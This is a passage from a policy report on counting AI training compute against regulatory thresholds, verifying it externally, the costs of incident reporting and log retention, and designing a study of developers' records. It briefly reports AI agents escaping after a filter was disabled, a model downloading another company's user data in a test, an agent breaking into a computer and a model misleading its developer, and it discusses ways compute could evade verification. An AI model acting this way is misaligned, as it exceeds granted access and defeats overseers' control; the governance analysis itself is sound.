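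The 85% figure for pre-training looks high. It is about twice what Llama 3.1 achieved, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they measured it when they describe the calculation. They may have used the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, which monitoring software often calls "utilisation", instead of the chip's average speed as a share of its peak, which is also commonly called "utilisation". A chip can be busy 85% of the time and still average 40% of its peak speed. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which meaning it intends, but the formula only works with the share of peak speed.

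If the pre-training ran at 40%, Thomson's total would fall from 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training would correspond to roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, which the developer could check against its training log.

None of this affects whether the training run passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Chen and colleagues point out that even at full speed the chips would have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold of 10^25. Calculating that upper limit requires only the chip-hours and the peak speed, so a developer can use it to rule out passing a threshold without measuring utilisation. This method wouldn't work for Apertus, whose upper limit is about twice the threshold.

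*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, shows why developers should not apply one utilisation figure to every stage. The model's developers multiplied the average speed in each phase by its hours and got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Later fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000 chip-hours and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 8% of the chips' peak speed, compared with about 20% for the whole project. Using the 20% figure for this stage would not change the total much because the stage was so small, but the same error could matter in a project that spent half its chip-hours on reinforcement learning.

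### Where the calculations go wrong

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter and token, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8. The Commission excludes this recomputation from the total. The design formula leaves it out, but a counter on the chip would include it. If a counter showed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run with full recomputation, only about 9 × 10^24 would count, and the model would be under the EU threshold.

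Chips can also store numbers in different formats, and they work faster with shorter ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second in common 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. The Commission counts each operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer using the hardware formula therefore has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in, and measure utilisation against the same peak. If it combines the 16-bit peak with utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak, it will report half the true total. The design formula avoids this problem because it doesn't use chip speed.

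Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Chen and colleagues note that the design formula still roughly works for these models if P is the number of active parameters. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Training such a model on 5 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but a developer that used all 397 billion parameters in the formula would report 1.2 × 10^25, which is 23 times too high. The Commission offers the formula for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters, so a developer of a sparse model could easily make this mistake.

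Long runs rarely finish without interruption. When a chip fails, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats any work done since. The 6 million chip-hours in *Apertus* leave out the time for loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. The developers estimate that, with overheads, the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The hours and the utilisation used to calculate a total have to cover the same period. Combining the 8.8 million chip-hours with the 32% utilisation implied by the 6 million figure would give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 50% more than the developers' own estimate.

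Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because the model spends much of its training generating practice attempts. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from that token takes about 6 more. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 20 trillion tokens and its developer trains it on 5 trillion of them. Generation uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP and learning uses 3 × 10^24. If pre-training used 5 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, but a developer that left out generation would report 8 × 10^24 and conclude that the model was below the EU threshold of 10^25.

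To avoid this, a developer needs to record every token the model writes, including tokens that never affect the model. In the method Chen and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their scores. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, so a record of only the useful attempts would leave the whole group out.

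Scoring the attempts also takes compute. In each reinforcement-learning stage, Chen and colleagues set aside 32 chips to run the scoring models, which account for nearly 6% of the compute total. The researchers assumed that these chips had the same utilisation as the training chips, although scoring an answer is a different kind of work. The Commission doesn't specifically mention compute used for scoring, so another developer might leave it out.

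### Which errors matter near a threshold

Suppose a model's correct total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as Apertus's and below the EU threshold of 10^25. Each mistake below would raise its apparent total. The sizes of the last three mistakes come from the Apertus and Qwen figures above.

| Mistake | Apparent total (FLOP) | Wrongly above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting full recomputation | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
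| Using a peak speed that is twice too high | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Applying productive-time utilisation to all reserved hours | 1.0 × 10^25 | Just |
| Assuming 50% utilisation when the run achieved 32% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Using total instead of active parameters | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes, and above the American state threshold too |

Errors can also add up. Counting full recomputation alone would not push this model over the threshold, but also counting 10% of repeated work from restarts would.

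Understating the total could leave a powerful model outside the rules, while overstating it may create some unnecessary paperwork for a developer. The omissions in reinforcement learning therefore deserve more attention than their size alone suggests, and they are likely to become more important as developers use more of their compute for that stage.

Of these mistakes, only confusing total with active parameters could move a model at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP across the EU threshold. A developer could therefore start with a rough range, and calculate a more accurate figure only if the range includes a threshold or the EU requires a figure.

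### Checking the figure from outside

Anyone who knows a model's size and token count can redo the first calculation in seconds. But both numbers come from the developer, so an outsider would need other evidence to check them.

Cloud bills are the most practical source for estimating training compute. Performing 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take 2.8 million H100-hours at the chip's full 16-bit speed, or about 7 million at 40% utilisation. If a customer rented all its chips from one company and used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours, the bill would show that it had not passed the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic. A larger bill would not prove that it had, since the customer could have spent those hours on experiments, several small models or answering users' questions.

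Ansari classifies cloud records as ready to use now. He describes a proposal for cloud companies to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when it reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could stay below the warning levels by splitting its work among several cloud companies, unless those companies compared records.

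Outsiders can also count chips to see which companies could have trained a large model, though a count can't show whether they did. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, in a search that concentrated on large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could pass the EU's training-compute threshold in about a month.

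Electricity use is an imprecise check on reported compute. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can measure. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could deliberately hide. The limit became much tighter when an inspector could also repeat the declared work on the same kind of hardware.

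Software can also use power and network data to recognise what a cluster is doing. Ansari cites a study in which a classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in that study were cooperative, however, and Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in which such classifiers were less accurate on disguised workloads. Even an accurate classifier would only detect training, not measure the total compute used for a particular model.

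The chips themselves could in principle keep a trustworthy count. The H100 already has counters, but they are designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. A developer could then prove that a model's total was below some limit without revealing the exact figure. The researchers are confident that some version is technically feasible, but accept that early ones may have to compromise on security.

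It would also take years to install. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with the new components built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace existing chips in frontier AI development, starting from when a manufacturer begins work. Adding parts to existing chips or changing their software would be faster, though software changes alone would be easier to get around.

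Even if a counter registered every operation, including recomputation, safety tests and failed experiments, the developer would still need the scheduler's job labels to show which operations belonged to the model.

An auditor with access to the company's records could use a simpler method, "compute accounting", which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs, and then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

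For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours available in a year. If the company can account for 170 million of them, the remaining 5 million would produce about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is too little to train a hidden model above the EU threshold. At 100% utilisation, it would be enough. This check is much less reliable if the company has chips elsewhere that the auditor doesn't know about.

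Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification methods they examined still need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. They were considering agreements between governments, where a whole state might try to cheat. An ordinary company would find it much harder than a state to make false invoices, scheduler logs and training records agree with one another, especially if a supplier held some of them. The company is more likely to choose a favourable definition of training compute and calculate the total honestly, which chip counts and power meters cannot detect.

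### How little developers publish

The most detailed figures above come from open models and from companies that adapt them. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't appear to have published comparable breakdowns.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, shows what a useful disclosure would contain. It checks whether developers disclose the compute used in the final training run, preferably in FLOP and with an explanation of how they measured it. It also checks for the duration, the number of hardware hours, and the type and quantity of chips. Developers get no credit for disclosing the chips they generally use unless they identify those used for the model in question.

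According to *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), public data were enough to calculate chip-hours for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database. For 15% of the models, researchers could use the number of chips and the training time. For the other 11%, they had to work backwards from the type of chip and an estimate of total FLOP.

These shares cover only what developers publish, so they are poor evidence of what records developers keep. A developer that publishes nothing may still have excellent records, and it probably needs some to manage its chips and check its bills. But without published figures, outsiders have little to compare with a total that a company reports confidentially.

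### Matching the records to the required items

The table below covers the items that compute rules require, or that a developer needs to calculate them. "Recorded directly" means ordinary training records normally contain the item, although job labels and logs may be incomplete. The published reports support this for several open developers, but no outsider has checked it at the largest companies.

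| Data item | Status | Source or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Recorded directly | Scheduler log, invoice or equipment list |
| Chip-hours for one job | Recorded directly | Scheduler log; assigning the job to a model requires a label |
| Total and active parameters | Recorded directly | Training configuration |
| Tokens processed in the final pre-training run | Recorded directly | Experiment tracker or training configuration |
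| Average utilisation | Derivable by estimate | Training speed compared with peak speed |
| FLOP in the final pre-training run | Derivable by estimate | Either formula |
| FLOP in reinforcement learning | Derivable by estimate | Needs the tokens that the model wrote as well as those it learned from |
| FLOP for private synthetic data, under EU rules | Derivable by estimate | Needs labelled generation jobs, including discarded output |
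| Planned compute before training starts | Derivable by estimate | Training plan and chip reservations |
| Compute in another developer's original model | Derivable by estimate | Published size and token count, if they exist |
| FLOP for running models that score answers | Depends on an unsettled definition | Developers could reasonably include or exclude it |
| FLOP for synthetic data, abandoned runs and experiments, under state laws | Depends on an unsettled definition | Chip-hours may exist, but the laws don't specify whether they count |
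| Date on which the developer knew that a model would pass a threshold | Depends on an unsettled definition | Estimates change, and different staff may see them at different times |

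## What reporting costs, and what discourages keeping records

In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule on AI models and computing clusters would take companies 5,000 hours of work a year. It expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms, so the paperwork would have been a minor expense. But estimates like this mainly cover the time companies spend answering questions. Developers must also build and search the records behind the answers, and they have legal and commercial reasons to keep fewer records.

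### How officials estimate the burden

A burden estimate is an official forecast of the hours and money that respondents will spend on a required report. The basic calculation is:

Annual cost = respondents × reports per respondent per year × hours per report × hourly wage

The proposed annual federal survey of data centres would take each of an estimated 1,400 respondents about 8.7 hours, or 12,180 hours in total. At an assumed $80 an hour for staff time, it would cost the respondents about $970,000 a year in total.

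The Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2024) gives the 5,000 hours only as a total for all new respondents, with no breakdown by report and no wage. The total would have come to about 83 hours per report if 15 companies had reported every quarter, or 250 if five had. The department planned to send each company detailed questions only after the company had notified it, so outsiders could not check the estimate against a finished questionnaire.

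The figures are much larger for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and finance, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. When CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024, it estimated that about 316,000 organisations might have to comply and that they would send roughly 25,000 reports a year, according to SecurityWeek. CISA put the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years.

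That total covers both the public and private sectors, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, puts the cost of compliance at about $1.4 billion. The other $1.2 billion is presumably mostly the government's cost of running the system.

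The $1.4 billion total works out to about $6,700 for each of the 210,000 reports that CISA expected over the whole period, but filling in the form would account for only part of this. CISA's cost tables in the Federal Register (2024) have separate entries for learning about the rule, reporting, and preserving data and records. At most 8% of the organisations would file a report in a typical year, but all of them would need to find out whether the rule applied. By contrast, a law for a handful of AI developers would lead to very little spending on learning about the rule and possibly a great deal on each investigation.

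Nobody can yet compare CISA's estimate with real costs because the rule has not taken effect. The agency missed a legal deadline for the final rule in October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

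The final rule may also cost less than the version CISA priced. In February 2026 the agency asked for specific ways to reduce the burden, according to Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026). Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people took part in the meetings that followed in June.

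### What the estimates leave out

The basic formula, which multiplies the hours per form, works best when the respondent already has the answer on file. If the respondent has to build new records, that may be the largest cost, and the formula leaves it out unless the agency adds an amount for it.

Suppose a developer's scheduler doesn't label training jobs with the name of the model. If two engineers need six months to add labels to all the company's systems, that takes about 2,000 hours. If 15 companies had reported, each one's share of the Commerce Department's annual estimate would have been about a sixth of that. The company would do this work only once, and would probably find the labels useful for its own budgeting. Once the labels exist, someone might calculate the model's chip-hours in an afternoon, but the labels would not identify the jobs the company ran last year.

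Requiring companies to report on past years can be expensive. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told companies that had made or imported PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals, to report on every year from 2011 to 2022. The expected cost was nearly $1 billion, according to National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (2026). The EPA has since postponed the reporting period several times. It now plans to exempt imported articles, impurities and byproducts, among other things, and expects this to save industry 3.4 million hours.

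Companies probably had little reason to track some of these items, since an importer may never have known which chemicals its finished goods contained. An AI rule that covers only future incidents would avoid most of this problem, but a rule that requires compute totals for models developers have already trained would still face it.

Burden estimates can also miss the time companies spend on events they never report. If a developer spends half an hour on each of 1,000 alerts and finds one reportable incident, it has spent 500 hours before starting the report. The rule doesn't cause all of that work, though, because a careful developer would have looked into the alerts anyway.

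### What it costs to store transcripts

Storage is one of the easier costs to estimate. Suppose a developer's models read and write a trillion tokens a day, and the developer wants to keep the text for 180 days.

- At 4 bytes per token, a day's text takes up 4 terabytes.
- Over 180 days, this adds up to 720 terabytes, or 720,000 gigabytes.
- At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing it costs $14,400 a month once the archive is full.

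All of these inputs are assumptions. Backups and faster storage would raise the cost, and compressing the text would lower it. Storage would still be a small part of the cost of running the models. If the developer spent only 10 cents to process each million tokens, processing would cost about $3 million a month, and storing the text would add less than 0.5%.

The company could spend far more if its logs stored the same text repeatedly. An agent's input at each step often includes its earlier text. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but a log that saves the full input at every step will contain about 5 million. If all the company's logs repeated text in this way, the monthly bill would rise from $14,400 to about $720,000. The company can avoid this by storing each piece of text once.

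At the same price, one 2-terabyte snapshot (checkpoint) of a trillion-parameter model would cost $40 a month to keep. The total depends on how often the developer saves one:

| What the developer keeps for 180 days | Storage | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All text, stored once | 720 terabytes | $14,400 |
| All text, with the full input repeated at every step | 36,000 terabytes | $720,000 |
| One snapshot a day from one training run | 360 terabytes | $7,200 |
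| One snapshot an hour from one training run | 8,640 terabytes | $172,800 |

A developer with ten training runs would pay ten times as much to store snapshots. Snapshots that can be used to resume training would also be several times larger, because they include extra numbers that the training software keeps for each parameter. Storage costs are therefore a reasonable objection to keeping every snapshot, but a weak one to keeping transcripts.

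### Searching costs more than storing

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and asked for a large number of ChatGPT conversations as evidence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs and 36 weeks to prepare 120 million. The company said staff would have to retrieve the logs from an offline system and remove sensitive details, such as addresses and passwords.

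OpenAI said the logs often contained more than 5,000 words. If they averaged 5,000 words, at 6 bytes per word, all 20 million would fit into 600 gigabytes and cost about $12 a month to store at the price above. OpenAI was resisting the request, so it had a reason to give a high estimate of how long the work would take. But even if the work took only three weeks, the labour would cost far more than the storage.

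The estimate also suggests that much of the work is setup, because six times as many logs would take only three times as long. A developer that built its search and redaction tools in advance could probably respond to a regulator faster, and it would rarely need to prepare millions of conversations for an incident report.

Reading agents' transcripts is expensive too. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, enough to pay for more than two years of storage in the example above.

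### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked OpenAI to delete a conversation or a privacy law called for deletion, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most businesses that used the API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI argued that keeping deleted chats and API logs beyond its usual 30 days broke its privacy promises to users.

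OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the news organisations had listed.

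The order is evidence that a large developer can stop deleting its customers' logs when it has to. OpenAI set up separate tables for the data and said only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. It publicly objected to the demand's breadth and effect on privacy, but did not mention the cost of storage. The order covered customers' conversations, so it provides no similar evidence about training runs.

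The later stages of the case show why a company might regret keeping so much, since courts can demand people's notes as well as machine logs. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations. In March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

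Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, a commentary for companies' lawyers, points out that the dispute was possible because OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. A cautious lawyer would conclude that companies should delete more of their logs and do so sooner.

But deleting records is also risky, because American courts can penalise a company for losing electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. The agreement of October 2025 left that rule in place. The news organisations have asked for sanctions against OpenAI and want it to recover deleted chats, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Wang had not decided on sanctions by March. Logs can also help the company that kept them. According to the National Law Review, Wang thought some of the conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that copyright law permits its use of the articles.

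### Lawyers, privacy and zero retention

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by involving lawyers in an investigation from the start. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies preparing for CIRCIA to assess events "as part of a privileged internal investigation". Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) recommends having outside lawyers direct even practice exercises, to help keep them privileged.

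Privilege generally protects communications, not the underlying facts. If an engineer writes to the company's lawyer that an agent escaped because someone had turned off a filter, the company may be able to withhold the message, but attaching the filter's settings or the agent's transcript doesn't make them privileged. A regulator could still ask for those raw records, but might not get the clearest explanation of them. If lawyers restrict who can read that explanation, the company's own engineers may not see it either.

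Privacy law gives companies another reason to delete records. European law, for example, generally allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. A legal duty to keep incident records for a fixed period could provide such a purpose, but the mere chance of needing them one day probably would not.

Records of training and tests should raise fewer privacy problems than customers' chats, but they can still contain personal data. One of Anthropic's models downloaded another company's user data in bulk during a misconfigured test. If a transcript contains the stolen data, keeping it as evidence also means keeping a copy of that data. The developer might have to redact the working copy and restrict access to the original.

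Customers such as law firms and hospitals might reasonably prefer zero-retention contracts, since nobody can demand transcripts that the developer doesn't have. A developer that insisted on keeping transcripts could lose these customers to a competitor that didn't, unless both were required to keep them.

### What critics expect to go wrong

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. He hoped that companies and governments would build similar collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he explains why, after eight years, this has mostly not happened.

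A person suing for damages must show harm, and an honest incident record of what went wrong and why could give their lawyer the evidence. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have the strongest reason not to write about them. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. OpenAI also faces a growing number of product liability cases.

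But McGregor says many companies collect "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, that avoid words like "harm". A developer might tell a researcher that it has no incident records, even though its bug tracker contains hundreds of useful entries.

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders might see only the new requirement and not the incident that prompted it. He advises governments, which have decades of experience with confidential reports of software flaws, to begin with security incidents for that reason. The Hugging Face attack would fit well into such a system, but an incident in which a model misleads its developer without breaking into anything might not.

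The Frontier Model Forum is more concerned about the quality of reports. Its May 2026 brief argues that a broad definition of an incident would make serious incidents harder to find among minor ones, and that a vague definition would lead companies to report different things. The Forum wants mandatory reports to cover clearly defined events, and says voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a reporting duty.

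Many critics of CIRCIA similarly told CISA that its proposed definition would flood the agency with unimportant reports, and that the form asked victims for sensitive information, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The risk of a flood of reports depends on which events the rule covers. A flood seems very unlikely under the state AI laws, which cover so few companies and events. Requiring developers to send a full report on every control incident and near miss would be a problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of events. The Forum's members, who include both companies, would benefit from a narrow definition, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

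Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the Commerce Department's compute thresholds for reporting could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first objection is familiar and well founded, since compute is only a rough guide to capability. The second is less persuasive because the rule would have applied only to a few well-resourced companies, though the objection would be stronger if training at that scale became cheap.

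### Whether legal protection would produce more reports

Governments can address some of these concerns by keeping reports confidential. The Commerce Department would have treated companies' answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information would harm national defence. California similarly exempts incident reports from its public records law. These rules keep the reports from newspapers and competitors, but a person suing the company can still ask it for the original logs.

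A legislature could go further and stop anyone from using an incident report as evidence in a lawsuit. A company could then describe its mistakes to the government without helping the people suing it. If the protection covered only the report, injured people could still use the transcripts and settings to prove what happened. If it covered those as well, a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by attaching it to a report.

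This kind of protection would reduce the risk of filing a report more than the risk of keeping good records. A company worried about its transcripts would still have a reason to delete them early, unless the law required it to keep them. CISA's proposed rule would require organisations both to report incidents and to keep related information for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). But an organisation that never reported an incident might already have deleted the evidence by the time CISA asked about it.

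Aviation is the usual example of protection encouraging reporting. McGregor argues that people in aviation report failures because they know the system exists to prevent the same failures from happening again, not to punish anyone. He doesn't give figures for reporting before and after aviation introduced such protection. Protection could also work differently in AI development, because a plane crash is obvious and brings public investigators whether or not the airline reports it, while an AI developer may be the only one that knows about an incident.

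The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information that recipients could use only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. This suggests that developers will share some information when they trust the recipients and know how they will use it. But the Forum's brief doesn't give the number of exchanges, and the Forum is judging its own programme. Sharing a newly discovered way to trick a chatbot is also less risky for a developer than admitting that its agent broke into someone's computer.

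CIRCIA may eventually provide better evidence, because CISA already accepts voluntary reports and could compare their number and quality with those of reports it receives after the rule takes effect. The effect of legal protection would still be hard to isolate, since reporting will become compulsory at the same time and CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that don't report.

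## How findings about records can shape a reporting rule

A government could ask AI developers what their records contain before it decides what a reporting rule will require. The rule can then require developers to report information they already record, and to start recording any other information before they have to report it. Such a study would take months, and incidents would continue in the meantime, so there is a good case for keeping the study short and having a simple interim rule while it runs.

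### A study of AI developers' records

The design below applies the Census Bureau's method to AI developers. The sample, questions and timings are only suggestions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Researchers should approach about a dozen organisations, including all of these labs and a few companies whose models are close to a legal compute threshold, since small differences in how compute is counted matter most to those companies. They should also approach two or three cloud companies, which hold records of chip-hours, and a firm that runs tests for developers and may have its own transcripts.

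At each developer, the researchers would need to interview four groups of staff:

- Infrastructure staff know what the scheduler logs and whether training jobs carry a model's name.
- Security staff handle alerts, access records and incident tickets.
- Evaluation staff know which transcripts and saved copies of a model the company keeps, and what each test was meant to provoke.
- Legal staff help decide which events to report and when the company must stop deleting records.

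Interviewing the groups separately would help reveal what one part of the company knows and another doesn't, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

Researchers could show each respondent a mock inventory of logs in place of the Census Bureau's mock chart of accounts. The respondent would mark which logs the company has, where they are and when the company deletes them. The researchers would then go through a draft reporting form with the respondent. Many prompts in the Census Bureau's guide would need little change: what did you include in this number, what did you exclude, whom would you have to ask, and what do you do if you don't know where to find something?

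| Draft data item | Whom to ask first | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Date of discovery | Security | Which timestamps exist, and which one the company would report |
| Model version | Evaluation | Whether a record connects each agent run to a saved model |
| Number of incidents | Security and evaluation | Whether 50 agents exploiting one flaw count as one event or 50 |
| Near misses | Security | Whether blocked actions and bug reports are stored under another name |
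| Reason for not reporting an event | Legal | Whether anyone writes the decision down |
| Compute in pre-training | Infrastructure | Whether chip-hours, tokens and utilisation cover the same period |
| Compute in reinforcement learning | Infrastructure | Whether logs include text that the model wrote but did not learn from |

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's open problems, because nobody has settled whether repeats of the same failure count separately. A company can't determine its total from its logs until the rule defines what counts as a separate incident.

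The study should finish with a timed exercise in two parts, to test what staff can actually retrieve.

In the first part, researchers would pick an old alert and three random agent runs from the scheduler log, one each from 30, 90 and 180 days ago. The different ages would show roughly when the records start to disappear. Researchers should choose the cases themselves, because a company would naturally offer its tidiest one. The company would have 72 hours, New York's reporting deadline, to produce the transcript, model version, network connections and any related tickets. Researchers would record how many people worked on the request, for how long, and what was missing.

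In the second part, two employees would separately calculate the training compute of the same model. If they got 2.0 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the difference would be well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows. If they got 2.0 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25, researchers could compare their worksheets to see whether the employees had used different records or interpreted the definition differently.

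The exercise might also be useful to the developer. It could serve as one of the drills that NIST, NSA and CISA already recommend, which cover detecting and reporting incidents.

NIST would be a plausible host. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a community of interest on AI incident management, which could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. NIST does not enforce AI laws, so companies would have less reason to fear giving frank answers to NIST than to a regulator. A statistical agency could probably promise stronger confidentiality, but it would need to hire people who understand training logs.

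### The trouble with a dozen organisations

If one of the five leading AI developers refused to take part, the study would lose a fifth of its most important group, and possibly the company with the worst records.

It would be hard to keep the answers anonymous. Suppose the study reported that four of the five leading developers keep evaluation transcripts for at least six months. Anthropic has revealed that it kept a transcript from January until August, so readers would assume that it was one of the four and start guessing about the others. The developer that deleted its transcripts sooner would know that all four of its competitors kept theirs for at least six months.

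Researchers could get around much of this by publishing findings about questions instead of companies. For example, reporting that at least one developer could not separate the compute used for synthetic data would show that a draft question needs work. Officials don't need a precise percentage, because with so few respondents even one that can't answer is a problem. But the public could not check the findings, which matters because the companies in the study would probably also be lobbying over the rule. An independent reviewer with access to the interview notes would help.

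A regulator could also give companies a reason to take part. If a developer declined to show that a question was difficult to answer, the regulator could assume that the developer was able to answer it.

### Matching the rule to the records

The study's findings could differ between data items, even within the same company. Each finding suggests a different way to write the rule.

| Finding | Response | Example |
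|---|---|---|
| The record exists | Require the item | Time of the first alert |
| The record exists in another form | Change the definition, or accept an estimate with its method | Training compute calculated from chip-hours |
| The information comes late | Ask for it in a later report | Contributing factors |
| The record does not exist | Require developers to keep it, then require them to report it | Written reasons for deciding that an event was not reportable |

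When a record exists in a different form from the one the rule requires, the regulator must either change its definition or make the company convert its figures. Changing the definition is better if the new version still measures what the regulator cares about. If only the pre-training total is easy to calculate, for example, a rule that required only that figure would be convenient but would omit a growing share of compute. An estimate of the full total would be more useful, if the company explained its method. The National Law Review's guide to New York's law already advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, and a regulator could ask for a copy.

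Staged reports work well for information that comes late. The Future of Life Institute says that under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer follows its first report with updates every four weeks, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. When quick reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send only a simple notice at first, and a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for one.

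Dropping a question because no record exists would reward companies for keeping poor records. A rule might instead require developers to log failed monitors from 1 July 2027 and report them from 1 January 2028. The six months in between would give companies time to build the log and find mistakes in it. Requiring only new records would also avoid the difficulty EPA created when it asked chemical companies for 12 years of past data.

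The choice of evidence to preserve also affects which incidents anyone can later prove. TinyFish's commentary *what the evidence list actually defines* makes this argument about SAFE, a proposed incident framework with nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. If a list left out permissions, for instance, investigators might know that an agent had opened a file but not whether it was allowed to.

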